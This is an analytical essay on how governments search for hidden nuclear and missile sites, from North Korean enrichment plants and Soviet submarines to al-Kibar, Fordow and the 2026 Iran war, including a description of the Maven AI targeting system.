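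In August 2024, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) still described Kangson only as a complex that shared features with the Yongbyon plant, and recorded a new annex built there between February and April. On 13 September, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), from the news service NK Pro, reports that NK Pro and Middlebury researchers matched the pictures to Kangson, which had just gained floor space. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reports that some experts still thought Kim might have been at Yongbyon or a third site.

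The IAEA, which has never been inside Kangson, now calls it an enrichment facility, and in August 2026 it reported signs that the annex had started operating in January. The identification is probably right, but only North Korea's own photographs persuaded people who had been studying its roof for years.

### How many plants and how many warheads

The IAEA's latest reports describe rapid growth. In August 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing photographs of Kim's visit in June with satellite images taken during construction, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency thought the building could hold up to 28 cascades. But it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much they ran, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears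 to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

Even the number of enrichment sites is disputed. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, named the city of Kusong as a third, alongside Yongbyon and Kangson. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kusong comes into spotlight* (2026) shows how little public evidence there is for this. In 2016 a think tank cited an unnamed official who thought an aircraft factory there might once have held up to 300 centrifuges, and in 2024 a RAND researcher mentioned a large underground facility nearby. Chung's ministry also cited a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but the center's Korea chair replied that it was about explosive triggers, not enrichment. The United States accused Chung of leaking its intelligence and cut back what it shared with Seoul. That reaction suggests Washington takes Kusong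 seriously, but it gives outsiders no evidence they can check.

Two groups have estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the known plants could make. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, counted centrifuges in North Korea's photographs and calculated how many would fit in the new building. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) gives a later estimate by VERTIC, a British group that researches arms control verification.

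| Estimate | Plants included | Capacity (SWU a year) | Weapons-grade uranium (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Lair | Kangson and the older halls at Yongbyon | 49,856 | 232 |
| Lewis and Lair | The same, plus the new Yongbyon plant | 65,600–70,848 | 305–330 |
| VERTIC | The same, plus the new Yongbyon plant | 90,900 | 375 |

VERTIC's figure for capacity is 28% to 39% higher than Lewis and Lair's, but its figure for uranium is only 14% to 23% higher. The uranium totals are closer because VERTIC assumes that each kilogram takes about 242 SWU, whereas Lewis and Lair assume about 215. Neither estimate includes Kusong or any undiscovered plant.

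Past production is even harder to estimate, because the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material. 38 North calculated that by the end of 2020 the Yongbyon halls could have produced up to 33 tonnes of reactor fuel or about 705 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. It estimated that 47 kilograms would be enough for two crude bombs. So a single building whose size and age are fairly well known could have supplied the uranium for anywhere from 0 to 30 bombs.

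Most published estimates of North Korea's arsenal are between 50 and 60 warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites nongovernmental experts who think North Korea has assembled about 50 and has material for up to 90. The Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 60 in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, raised its estimate from 50 to 60 this year. The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026) reports that President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August.

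This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the published figures are closer to repeats of one estimate than to independent confirmations. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that their SIPRI tables summarise their own work for the Federation and for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that North Korea had 127 to 150 warheads (Jung, 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads, could reach 400*). He worked from production rates and the recent expansion of the plants, whereas Kristensen and Korda also consider what forces a country has to carry its warheads. A 2017 estimate by the American Defense Intelligence Agency, reported by The Diplomat, gives Lee some support. The agency thought North Korea had material for at least 60 weapons and was adding enough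 for 12 a year. At that rate, it would have had enough for 156 by 2025 (60 + 8 × 12). But American intelligence also believed that Kangson produced twice as much as Yongbyon. From the later photographs, Lewis and Lair estimated the output of Kangson's original hall at 73 kilograms a year, compared with 86 for the two Yongbyon halls that existed at the time. The American estimate may therefore have been too high, and it was of material, not finished warheads.

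### What a roof or a mountain hides

Plutonium is much easier to estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) could estimate the output of one reprocessing campaign at four to six kilograms, partly because the reactor that makes the plutonium is easy to see. Reactors give off a great deal of heat, and when Yongbyon's newer reactor started up in late 2023, the IAEA saw steam and melting ice where its cooling water entered the river.

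That reactor is designed to produce 100 megawatts of heat. Modern commercial centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if North Korea's older machines use four times as much, a plant with a capacity of 16,000 SWU a year would draw only about 365 kilowatts on average (16,000 × 200 ÷ 8,760 hours). At full power, the reactor gives off more than 250 times as much heat. An ordinary factory can easily use as much electricity as the centrifuges, so an analyst can learn very little from a power line to the site.

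Analysts studying Yongbyon have done better than this by working out what particular parts of the roof cover. Vapour from the cooling units and stains on the roof show that the air conditioning is on, but operators would want it on even when the centrifuges were idle. Snow melting above the stations that feed uranium gas into the cascades is better evidence of enrichment, because workers heat those stations only when the plant is running. But analysts knew where the stations were partly because Hecker's team had visited the plant and reported their location.

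Putting the plant underground removes most of these clues. Cameras cannot see through rock, and satellite radar penetrates a few metres of very dry ground at best. Rock conducts heat so slowly that warmth from a chamber 30 metres down would take decades to reach the surface. Satellites can still see the entrances, air vents, traffic and excavated rock.

None of these clues shows what is inside a tunnel. An entrance shows what size of vehicle can get in, and warm air from a vent shows that someone is using the tunnel. Traffic shows when it is being used, but even when railcars were visible in the open at Yongbyon, 38 North's analysts could not establish which building had loaded or unloaded them. Spoil gives a rough idea of a tunnel's volume but not its layout. At Kumchang-ri the reported volume was large enough for a reactor, but the layout, which only visitors could measure, helped to rule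 one out.

A centrifuge plant also needs much less space than there was at Kumchang-ri. Kangson's main hall has about 2,600 square metres of floor, and Heinonen says a centrifuge hall needs to be six metres high. Those dimensions give a volume of about 15,600 cubic metres, or 4% of the reported excavation at Kumchang-ri. North Korea builds so much underground that an analyst who treated every tunnel of that size as a possible enrichment plant would have a very long list.

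A warhead fits in a small room, and North Korea has test-fired missiles from trucks, trains and submarines. A searcher therefore has to consider road and railway tunnels and harbours as well as known bases, much as with Iran's underground missile sites. Lieber and Press have modelled how well sensors could monitor North Korea's launchers on the road, but sensors can't detect a launcher inside a tunnel until it comes out.

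### How well concealment has worked

North Korea hid a centrifuge hall in the middle of its best-known nuclear site, and ran another near its capital for perhaps 15 years before the public heard of it. But it has been much less successful at hiding recent construction. Builders started on the second Yongbyon plant in mid-December 2024, according to Beyond Parallel (2026). The IAEA drew attention to the building in June 2025, a year before North Korea showed it publicly. In September 2026, NK Pro's analyst took only about two weeks to report a new annex to the older plant (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*). The IAEA confirmed the finding in November.

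Both of these successes were at Yongbyon, which analysts watch constantly, and the new plant there looked like one they already knew. Kangson was a field in 2001, and nobody had a reason to watch it. Finding it changed where analysts look. Dill, Laboon and colleagues explain in *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility* that Kangson's closeness to Pyongyang made them reconsider their assumption that nuclear sites were remote. They then identified Wollo-ri as a suspected warhead factory. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, so the identification might be a success or a false alarm.

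Concealment has also worked less well than public knowledge suggests. American intelligence agencies had suspected Kangson for about eight years before Lewis's team found it, and they may know of other sites today. The Diplomat's sources said in 2018 that the agencies had already detected a third enrichment site, but didn't say where.

The number of missing sites can be estimated from the overlap between different searches, but for North Korea the result depends on whether a suspected plant at Kusong is real. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second. If the catches contain *a* and *b* fish, and *m* fish are in both, the estimated population is *ab*/*m*. North Korea has disclosed three enrichment plants, as PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* notes,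 and outsiders had publicly identified two of them beforehand. The estimate is then 3 × 2 ÷ 2 = 3, which implies that no plants remain unknown. If Kusong is also a real plant that outsiders found, the estimate rises to 3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5.

Even with larger numbers, the method would fail here because it assumes that a site's appearance in one catch does not affect its chance of appearing in the other. North Korea may have shown Kangson partly because foreigners had already named it, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Plants that satellites cannot recognise and Kim never shows would be in neither catch, so the estimate would be the same whether there were none or five.

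Constant imaging would settle some of the smaller disputes. It could show when digging starts, which building a truck or railcar serves, and whether uranium cylinders ever arrive at Kangson. Heinonen acknowledged that commercial satellites passed too rarely to be sure of seeing the cylinders. An archive of daily pictures would also let analysts review a site's whole history once they had reason to suspect it. Such an archive might not have shortened the three years American intelligence took to suspect Kangson after noticing the construction, because by then the difficulty was interpreting what analysts had seen.

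The size of the uranium stockpile depends on facts that no outside picture shows, such as how many centrifuges work and how far they enrich. In April 2026, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said production was "not easy to calculate" without visiting (Euronews, 2026). Hecker thought it would be easy to determine whether a plant was making fuel or bomb material with inspectors or instruments on site. But visits to enrichment plants would not show how much uranium goes into each warhead or where the finished warheads are.

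Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about. To learn whether a list of sites is complete, they would need the programme's records or people with wide knowledge of it. North Korea, like the Soviet Union, could keep the number of such people small by telling each worker very little. Heinonen warned that defectors' information may be years out of date, and the plants at Yongbyon have changed twice since the beginning of last year.

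## Searches that succeeded

Most of the searches described so far are well known because they went wrong. Wars and inquiries expose failures, but a government that has found a hidden weapon often keeps quiet about it. Green and Long note in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020) that some military capabilities work only while they are secret, because an opponent who learned of them could counter them. Governments may also stay silent to avoid a war. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 but did not admit it until March 2018 (Oleson, *The Destruction of Al Kibar*, 2019).

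Secrecy about successful searches makes searchers look worse than they are, while hiding places that nobody found make them look better. Suppose a state looks for 100 hidden sites, finds 60 and misses 40. If one find in ten becomes public, and half of the misses do, the public record contains 6 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 23%. If half of the finds become public but only one miss in ten does, the record contains 30 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 88%. The true rate is 60% in both cases. Misses come to light mainly when a government falls or a foreign army arrives, so the public record depends heavily on where that has happened.

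Outside experts have been too pessimistic about finding hidden weapons before. In the 1950s, most analysts at the RAND Corporation thought the United States could not find the Soviet Union's air bases. Long and Green's earlier article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), explains why they were wrong. American officials had debriefed over 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and spy planes had photographed many of the bases. From the summer of 1960, satellites could photograph the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts with clearance to see this intelligence, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods". Long and Green argue that scholars later made the same mistake about submarines and mobile missiles.

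### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones, to track submarines. Sound travels more slowly as the sea gets colder with depth, then faster again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so some stay trapped around that depth and can cross hundreds of miles with little loss, allowing the microphones to pick up distant submarines.

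The first Soviet nuclear submarines were noisy. Their machinery was fixed directly to the hull and produced steady tones that analysts could pick out from the background. In July 1962 a SOSUS array off Barbados detected one passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, more than 6,000 kilometres away. Geography also helped, because early Soviet submarine missiles had such a short range that the submarines had to come through this gap to threaten the United States.

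SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly, so aircraft or another submarine had to find its exact position. A 2005 article in the Navy's *Undersea Warfare* magazine, reprinted by the Submarine Force Museum, describes an example from March 1978. The Americans learned from Norwegian intelligence and their own satellites that a submarine with 16 nuclear missiles was about to leave port. SOSUS detected it rounding the north of Norway, and the American submarine *Batfish* intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea. After 51 hours, *Batfish* lost it in a storm. A patrol aircraft flew from Iceland to search, and two days later the Americans regained firm contact between Iceland and the Faroe Islands. *Batfish* then followed the submarine for 44 days and 8,870 nautical miles.

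The Soviet crew made their submarine easier to track by sticking to a rigid timetable. They came up to periscope depth twice a day and turned at set times to check for anyone behind them. They also kept using active sonar, which was very unusual for a missile submarine on patrol. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound that give away the sender's position.

American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the tactics and timing of Soviet submarine patrols. Intelligence centres combined these intercepts with other intelligence into a daily report on where each Soviet submarine was. David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify individual submarines by hull number, and so "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

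The Navy knew roughly how many missile submarines there were, an advantage that searchers in Iraq and North Korea lacked. American analysts could count the submarines because they were too big to build or dock in secret. If one was neither in port nor under surveillance at sea, the analysts at least knew it was missing.

### How much of the fleet they found

Lieber and Press make the strongest public claim, that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Long and Green more cautiously write that many in the Navy were confident they could target a substantial part of the force. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

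Both claims rest largely on what American officers and officials said about their own performance. The best check would be to compare American tracks with Soviet patrol logs, much as investigators compared pilots' Scud claims with Iraq's surviving launchers. Long and Green don't make this comparison, and most of what intercepts contributed is still classified. By 2005 the Navy had released reports of only two trailing operations, both heavily censored, for a museum exhibition in 2000, and it presumably didn't choose its worst operations.

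The Americans also missed some submarines. In October 1962 five Soviet submarines left for the Caribbean, and the Americans did not detect them until they encountered the ships blockading Cuba. According to the Submarine Force Museum, Soviet missile submarines periodically reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected in later years. In 1986 the American submarine *Augusta*, while following one Soviet submarine, reportedly collided with a second, undetected one that carried nuclear missiles. Even the *Batfish* patrol included a gap in contact of about two days, during which the Soviet submarine could have travelled some 400 nautical miles at the average speed of the later trail.

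Tracking also got harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced missiles that could reach the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect the submarines carrying them. Much of this water was too shallow for sound to travel far. The US Navy responded with ships towing long sonar arrays and with microphones it could lay quickly near the Soviet coast, and it could still try to follow submarines as they left port. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American submarine hunting and the following decade one of "acoustic parity". Jeremiah's confident recollection is about the later period.

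American officials also had a reason to sound confident. *Conceal or Reveal* points out that a secret capability cannot impress an opponent. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said publicly that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, had earlier called the icy seas along the Soviet coast "a beautiful place to hide".

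The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1983 that nobody could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, because the other side would take countermeasures. The history doesn't settle whether he was right. Bowers and Hiim (2021), in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, report that critics of disarming strikes still stress how hard it is to find, track and destroy many targets quickly. Even if a country achieved the remarkable intelligence feat of following nine submarines out of ten, the tenth could still fire 16 missiles.

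### Mobile missiles

The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-borne intercontinental missile, in 1985, and that July President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find ways to attack such weapons. According to an official history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the force.

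Long and Green reconstruct how the tracking may have worked. An SS-25 and its launch vehicle weighed about 105 tons, so only certain roads could carry them. The launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck and guards, and the crews probably talked to each other and to headquarters by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but the content of the messages could be more useful. For example, a crew might report being at "Location XYZ" on a day when satellite pictures show the launcher in a particular clearing. After enough such matches, analysts know which clearing the code name refers to, and the next decoded message that uses it gives them the launcher's exact position. This mapping takes years to build up before analysts can use it to find a launcher quickly.

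How well the United States could track Soviet mobile missiles is still secret. The National Security Agency's history covers the effort in two pages, both blacked out by censors. A Russian officer wrote that American satellites had located the SS-24, a missile carried by train, but he was relying on Western press reports, so his article isn't independent confirmation. The United States planned a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

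Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a misleading guide to nuclear missiles, partly because Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier. They doubt that a nuclear-armed state would do this, because it would delay orders, tie launchers to cables or meeting places, and leave crews cut off if an attack destroyed the lines. A government could let crews fire on their own authority, but few leaders would want to. Despite these drawbacks, a government that seriously feared a disarming strike might well accept slow retaliation in exchange for launchers that never transmit. Long and Green reply that the delay would give the attacker more time to search, but the extra time helps only if the attacker can find launchers without intercepting their messages.

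### The reactor at al-Kibar

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives an unusually full account of how the United States found the reactor. Information acquired in 2001 helped analysts make sense of older reports, and they concluded that North Korean nuclear specialists had probably been working with senior Syrian officials since about 1997. By 2003 they thought the project was nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know where it was. In 2005 a new lead pointed to the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite pictures of the area and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. Construction had probably started in 2001, so it had gone unnoticed for about four years.

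The building did not look like a reactor from above. It stood in a canyon and had no visible cooling system or large power supply. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, which had closely resembled the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The analysts' only good older picture was taken after these additions. More frequent pictures would probably have helped here, though not in the case of Yongbyon's centrifuge hall. Software that compared every large construction site with known reactors might have matched the outline before the builders covered it.

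In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground at the Syrian site, some of them inside the building. They showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the tubes for fuel and control rods. Officials would not say who had supplied them. Analysts tied the photographs to the building by matching its windows, doors and wall openings with those in satellite pictures. They had also matched some of the buildings that Curveball had described in Iraq, but that showed only that he knew the place, whereas the Syrian photographs also showed the reactor.

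Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. According to NTI, some outside experts and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, were sceptical that it had been a reactor. Syria tried to remove the evidence by demolishing the ruins, but this exposed heavy concrete structures laid out as the photographs suggested. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, and its head, Rafael Grossi, said the type was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

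### The plant at Fordow

Fordow is an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they had already known about it, and American officials said they thought Iran had disclosed the plant because it had learned that Western governments knew.

The three governments have never published their evidence in as much detail as the United States did for al-Kibar, so what first alerted them to the site remains uncertain. American officials said their agencies had watched it for several years before the announcement. The IAEA later reported that satellite pictures showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, so the work may have gone unnoticed for up to four or five years.

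American officials said they had waited to speak out about Fordow because tunnels at an early stage could have had many uses, as at Kumchang-ri. Iran's letter and an inspection in October 2009 confirmed that the plant was for enrichment. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor. Iran said it wanted a back-up that could survive an air attack.

### Conditions of success and failure

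| Search | Time to study the target | What searchers already knew | Kinds of evidence | Was the hider on guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile submarines | Decades | Roughly how many there were, how they sounded and how they behaved | Sonar, satellites, intercepts, allied intelligence | Yes, though crews may not have known when they were being followed |
| Al-Kibar | About ten years | What a similar reactor looked like | Reports on people and cargo, satellite pictures, ground photographs | Yes, but apparently unaware of the discovery |
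| Fordow | Several years | What a centrifuge plant needs | Mostly undisclosed | Yes, but apparently unaware of the discovery until 2009 |
| Iraqi Scuds, 1991 | About five months | Little about launch points or hiding places | Mainly warning satellites and aircraft | Yes |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | About 11 years | A great deal, but much of it out of date | Several kinds, less independent than they seemed | It had no weapons left to hide |

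The quality of the evidence explains more of the difference between al-Kibar and Iraq than time does. Time clearly helps, but American analysts had studied Iraq for over a decade before they got it wrong in 2002. At al-Kibar, analysts used a different kind of source to learn each of four things: who was involved, which region to search, which building to look at, and what was inside. In Iraq, analysts thought they had several sources for the mobile factories, but nearly all the detail came from one man.

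Searches sometimes succeeded against opponents who knew of the threat, because general knowledge of a threat does not make every crew change its habits in peacetime. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, had been selling the Soviet Union details of submarine operations and SOSUS since the late 1960s. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that public American statements must long ago have led Moscow to expect attacks on its missile submarines. Yet in 1978 a Soviet crew was still keeping to a timetable that *Batfish* could predict.

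Those habits might not have lasted in a crisis, which is when a disarming strike is most likely. Asked whether Soviet submarines would have behaved differently in wartime, the commander of *Batfish* answered, "You bet they would change their tactics and procedures." AI surveillance could probably learn an opponent's routines much faster than Cold War analysts did. But if the opponent has separate wartime procedures and rarely practises them, the software will have little data from which to learn them.

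### One site found, others missed

The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, called the Al-Kibar case "an excellent example" of how his agency worked against nuclear proliferation (Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar*, 2008). But the search had found the reactor and not where Syria would make its fuel or extract the plutonium. In the 2008 briefing, officials had high confidence that the site was a reactor but only low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found the other parts of a weapons programme. When a reporter asked where the uranium would have come from, they had nothing to share.

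Part of the answer came 18 years later. In 2024 IAEA inspectors took samples at three places linked to the reactor and found particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, according to Arms Control Today (2025). After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, his successors began cooperating with the agency, and in July 2026 they told it about an undeclared site. Inspectors had to tear down walls to get in, Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal inside. Some 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel itself, in an undeclared plant.

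Failing to find Syria's reactor fuel did little harm, because Syria could not turn it into plutonium without a reactor. Someone trying to stop a country from building its first bomb may need to find only one essential facility. An attacker trying to disarm a country that already has bombs cannot rely on finding a single target, because any weapon that remains can be used without the others.

The discovery of Fordow did not complete the search in Iran. When the IAEA closed its Syrian investigation in September 2026, it still could not resolve its questions about undeclared Iranian sites, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026).

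## A war fought with AI targeting tools: Iran in 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's known enrichment plants, including Fordow, in a 12-day campaign. On 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war, and a main aim was to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and their mobile launchers. This is the closest any war has come to testing AI surveillance against hidden missiles. Israel and the United States had better satellites than the coalition of 1991, drones that could circle for hours, control of the air, and an American AI system that combined data from many sensors.

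The results are hard to judge because the war is not over and investigators have not been able to inspect wrecks and count surviving launchers, as they did in Iraq. A ceasefire in early April was followed by new fighting in July, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). Most of the figures come from governments fighting the war or from officials who leaked intelligence anonymously.

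### What the Maven Smart System does

American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video that nobody had time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, illustrates the backlog with a 2022 statement by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to study a single day's pictures from its satellites.

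Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Maven puts these detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was already feeding it 179 sources of data. When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and missiles that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

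Users can ask questions about the data in ordinary English through a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war. A former technical chief of the project said such models could also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the system can go through damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

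People are supposed to check the software's labels and approve every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People also compiled many of the maps and records that the software combines, so its output depends partly on how well people kept those sources up to date.

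Maven's best-documented benefit is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible without it. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

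Those totals measure how quickly an air force can work through a list of targets, not what share of the hidden weapons was on the list. An air force could bomb 1,000 buildings whose locations it already knew in a day without finding a hidden launcher. Much of the White House total had nothing to do with missiles, as it included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

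### How the launcher hunt worked

Iran kept many of its launchers in "missile cities", tunnel networks under tens of feet of rock. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times article from 9 March, describes how the crews operated. They loaded the missile and entered its flight data inside the tunnel, which could take as little as an hour. Then they drove out to fire. At a site they had prepared and trained on, they could be ready in about ten minutes. At an unfamiliar roadside, they might need up to 30 minutes more because they had to steady the truck and recalculate their position.

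Firing a missile revealed the launcher's position, as it had in 1991. Satellites detected the heat and passed the coordinates to drones and jets already overhead. But the United States and Israel often did not have to wait for a launch. Sam Lair, a missile researcher, said they were catching launchers as they came out of the tunnels. They had collapsed some entrances and appeared to be watching the rest, so crews had to leave by an exit with a drone above it.

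Iran responded by spreading some launchers around the countryside and hiding them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. It had trained crews to work largely on their own, and they could borrow civilian cranes to load missiles. But trucks then had to bring new missiles to each launcher, and a drone could find the launcher by following the trucks.

### Conflicting counts

Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers by 9 March. Most of the later estimates reached the public through leaks. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, relied on three people familiar with American intelligence and on Israeli officials. Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* adds what Israeli ministers heard at a cabinet briefing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence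 shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes classified assessments from early May. Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, mentions a separate CIA assessment. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* repeats figures for November that American officials gave the Wall Street Journal.

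| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers | Missiles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Israel | Over 300 destroyed | – | The Irish Times |
| 9 March | Outside analysts | 100–200 left | – | The Irish Times |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps including buried ones | – | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational, excluding buried ones | 300–400 left | Britzky and colleagues; Ynetnews |
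| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% still in the field | About 70% of the pre-war stock left | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| May | CIA | Over three-quarters left | Over three-quarters left | Medill |
| November | US officials | – | 1,500–2,500 left | The Jerusalem Post |

The American government disputes the leaks. A Pentagon spokesman called the April report "completely wrong", and Cooper told senators in May that the published numbers were not accurate.

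Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* explains that Israel counts a launcher trapped in a bombed tunnel as lost, while the American count still includes it. If both governments' April estimates were otherwise correct, between 25% and 30% of Iran's launchers were intact but buried.

Iran reopened many of the buried sites. Strikes in early March damaged the access road to a missile base at Kangavar, in western Iran, and blocked the entrance, but several weeks later satellite pictures showed a newly paved road leading up to it. At Dezful, bombs buried the entrance in March, and within a few months Iranian crews were digging out the tunnels. By early May American agencies thought Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities. In November British analysts saw further digging and new buildings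 at two major missile sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026).

But if the April figure already included the buried launchers, reopened tunnels cannot explain why the American estimate rose from about half in April to about 70% in May. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers or brought out some that the Americans had not known about. The analysts may also have made a mistake in either month or counted differently each time.

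The May figure is also hard to reconcile with Israel's claim. If Iran had lost 300 launchers and still had 70%, it must have started with about 1,000. The estimates from 9 March imply a starting total of only 400 to 500, though the Financial Times warned that no reliable total existed. A 30% loss from that total would be 120 to 150 launchers, at most half of Israel's figure. Iran may have had about twice as many launchers as analysts thought, Israel may have included decoys, repairable launchers or launchers it had already counted, or the leaked estimate may be too high. Repair and replacement would account for some of the gap.

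The missile estimates are even further apart. Israeli ministers heard in early April that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left. A November intelligence estimate put production at about 50 a month, so seven months at that rate would have added 350, for a total of at most 750. This is half the lowest American figure for November, even before subtracting the missiles Iran has fired since. A Western official cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* says Russia has also supplied some. Russia would have had to send at least 750 to close the gap. The Israeli figure was probably much too low, or covered only missiles that Iran could reach at the time.

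American officials describe their November estimate as low-confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Jim Lamson, who used to analyse Iran's military for the CIA, said that such work could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". After nine months of war against a country that American satellites and drones had watched closely, the estimate's upper end was still 1,000 missiles above its lower end.

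### Finding launchers and destroying them

Many of Iran's missiles survived at sites the Americans had already found. The leaked May assessment lists 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz and reports that Iran could again use 30 of them. The Americans had evidently located every site on that list but had trouble destroying what was inside.

The Pentagon had a limited number of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it sealed many tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites. Officials called the results mixed. Other weapons were also running short. American forces used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number still in stock, and over 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year. Software that produces target lists faster makes such shortages worse. Some Israeli officers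 also blamed priorities, and one thought Israel should have concentrated on military sites instead of also bombing organs of the regime.

The search itself also failed at times. Two of Britzky and colleagues' sources said Iran had fired its launchers and then moved them before anyone could track them. They compared this with the trouble the United States had had with the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen. Finding launchers that had left the tunnels for barns and bridges was an ordinary search problem, and no one outside the two governments knows how many of them the drones missed.

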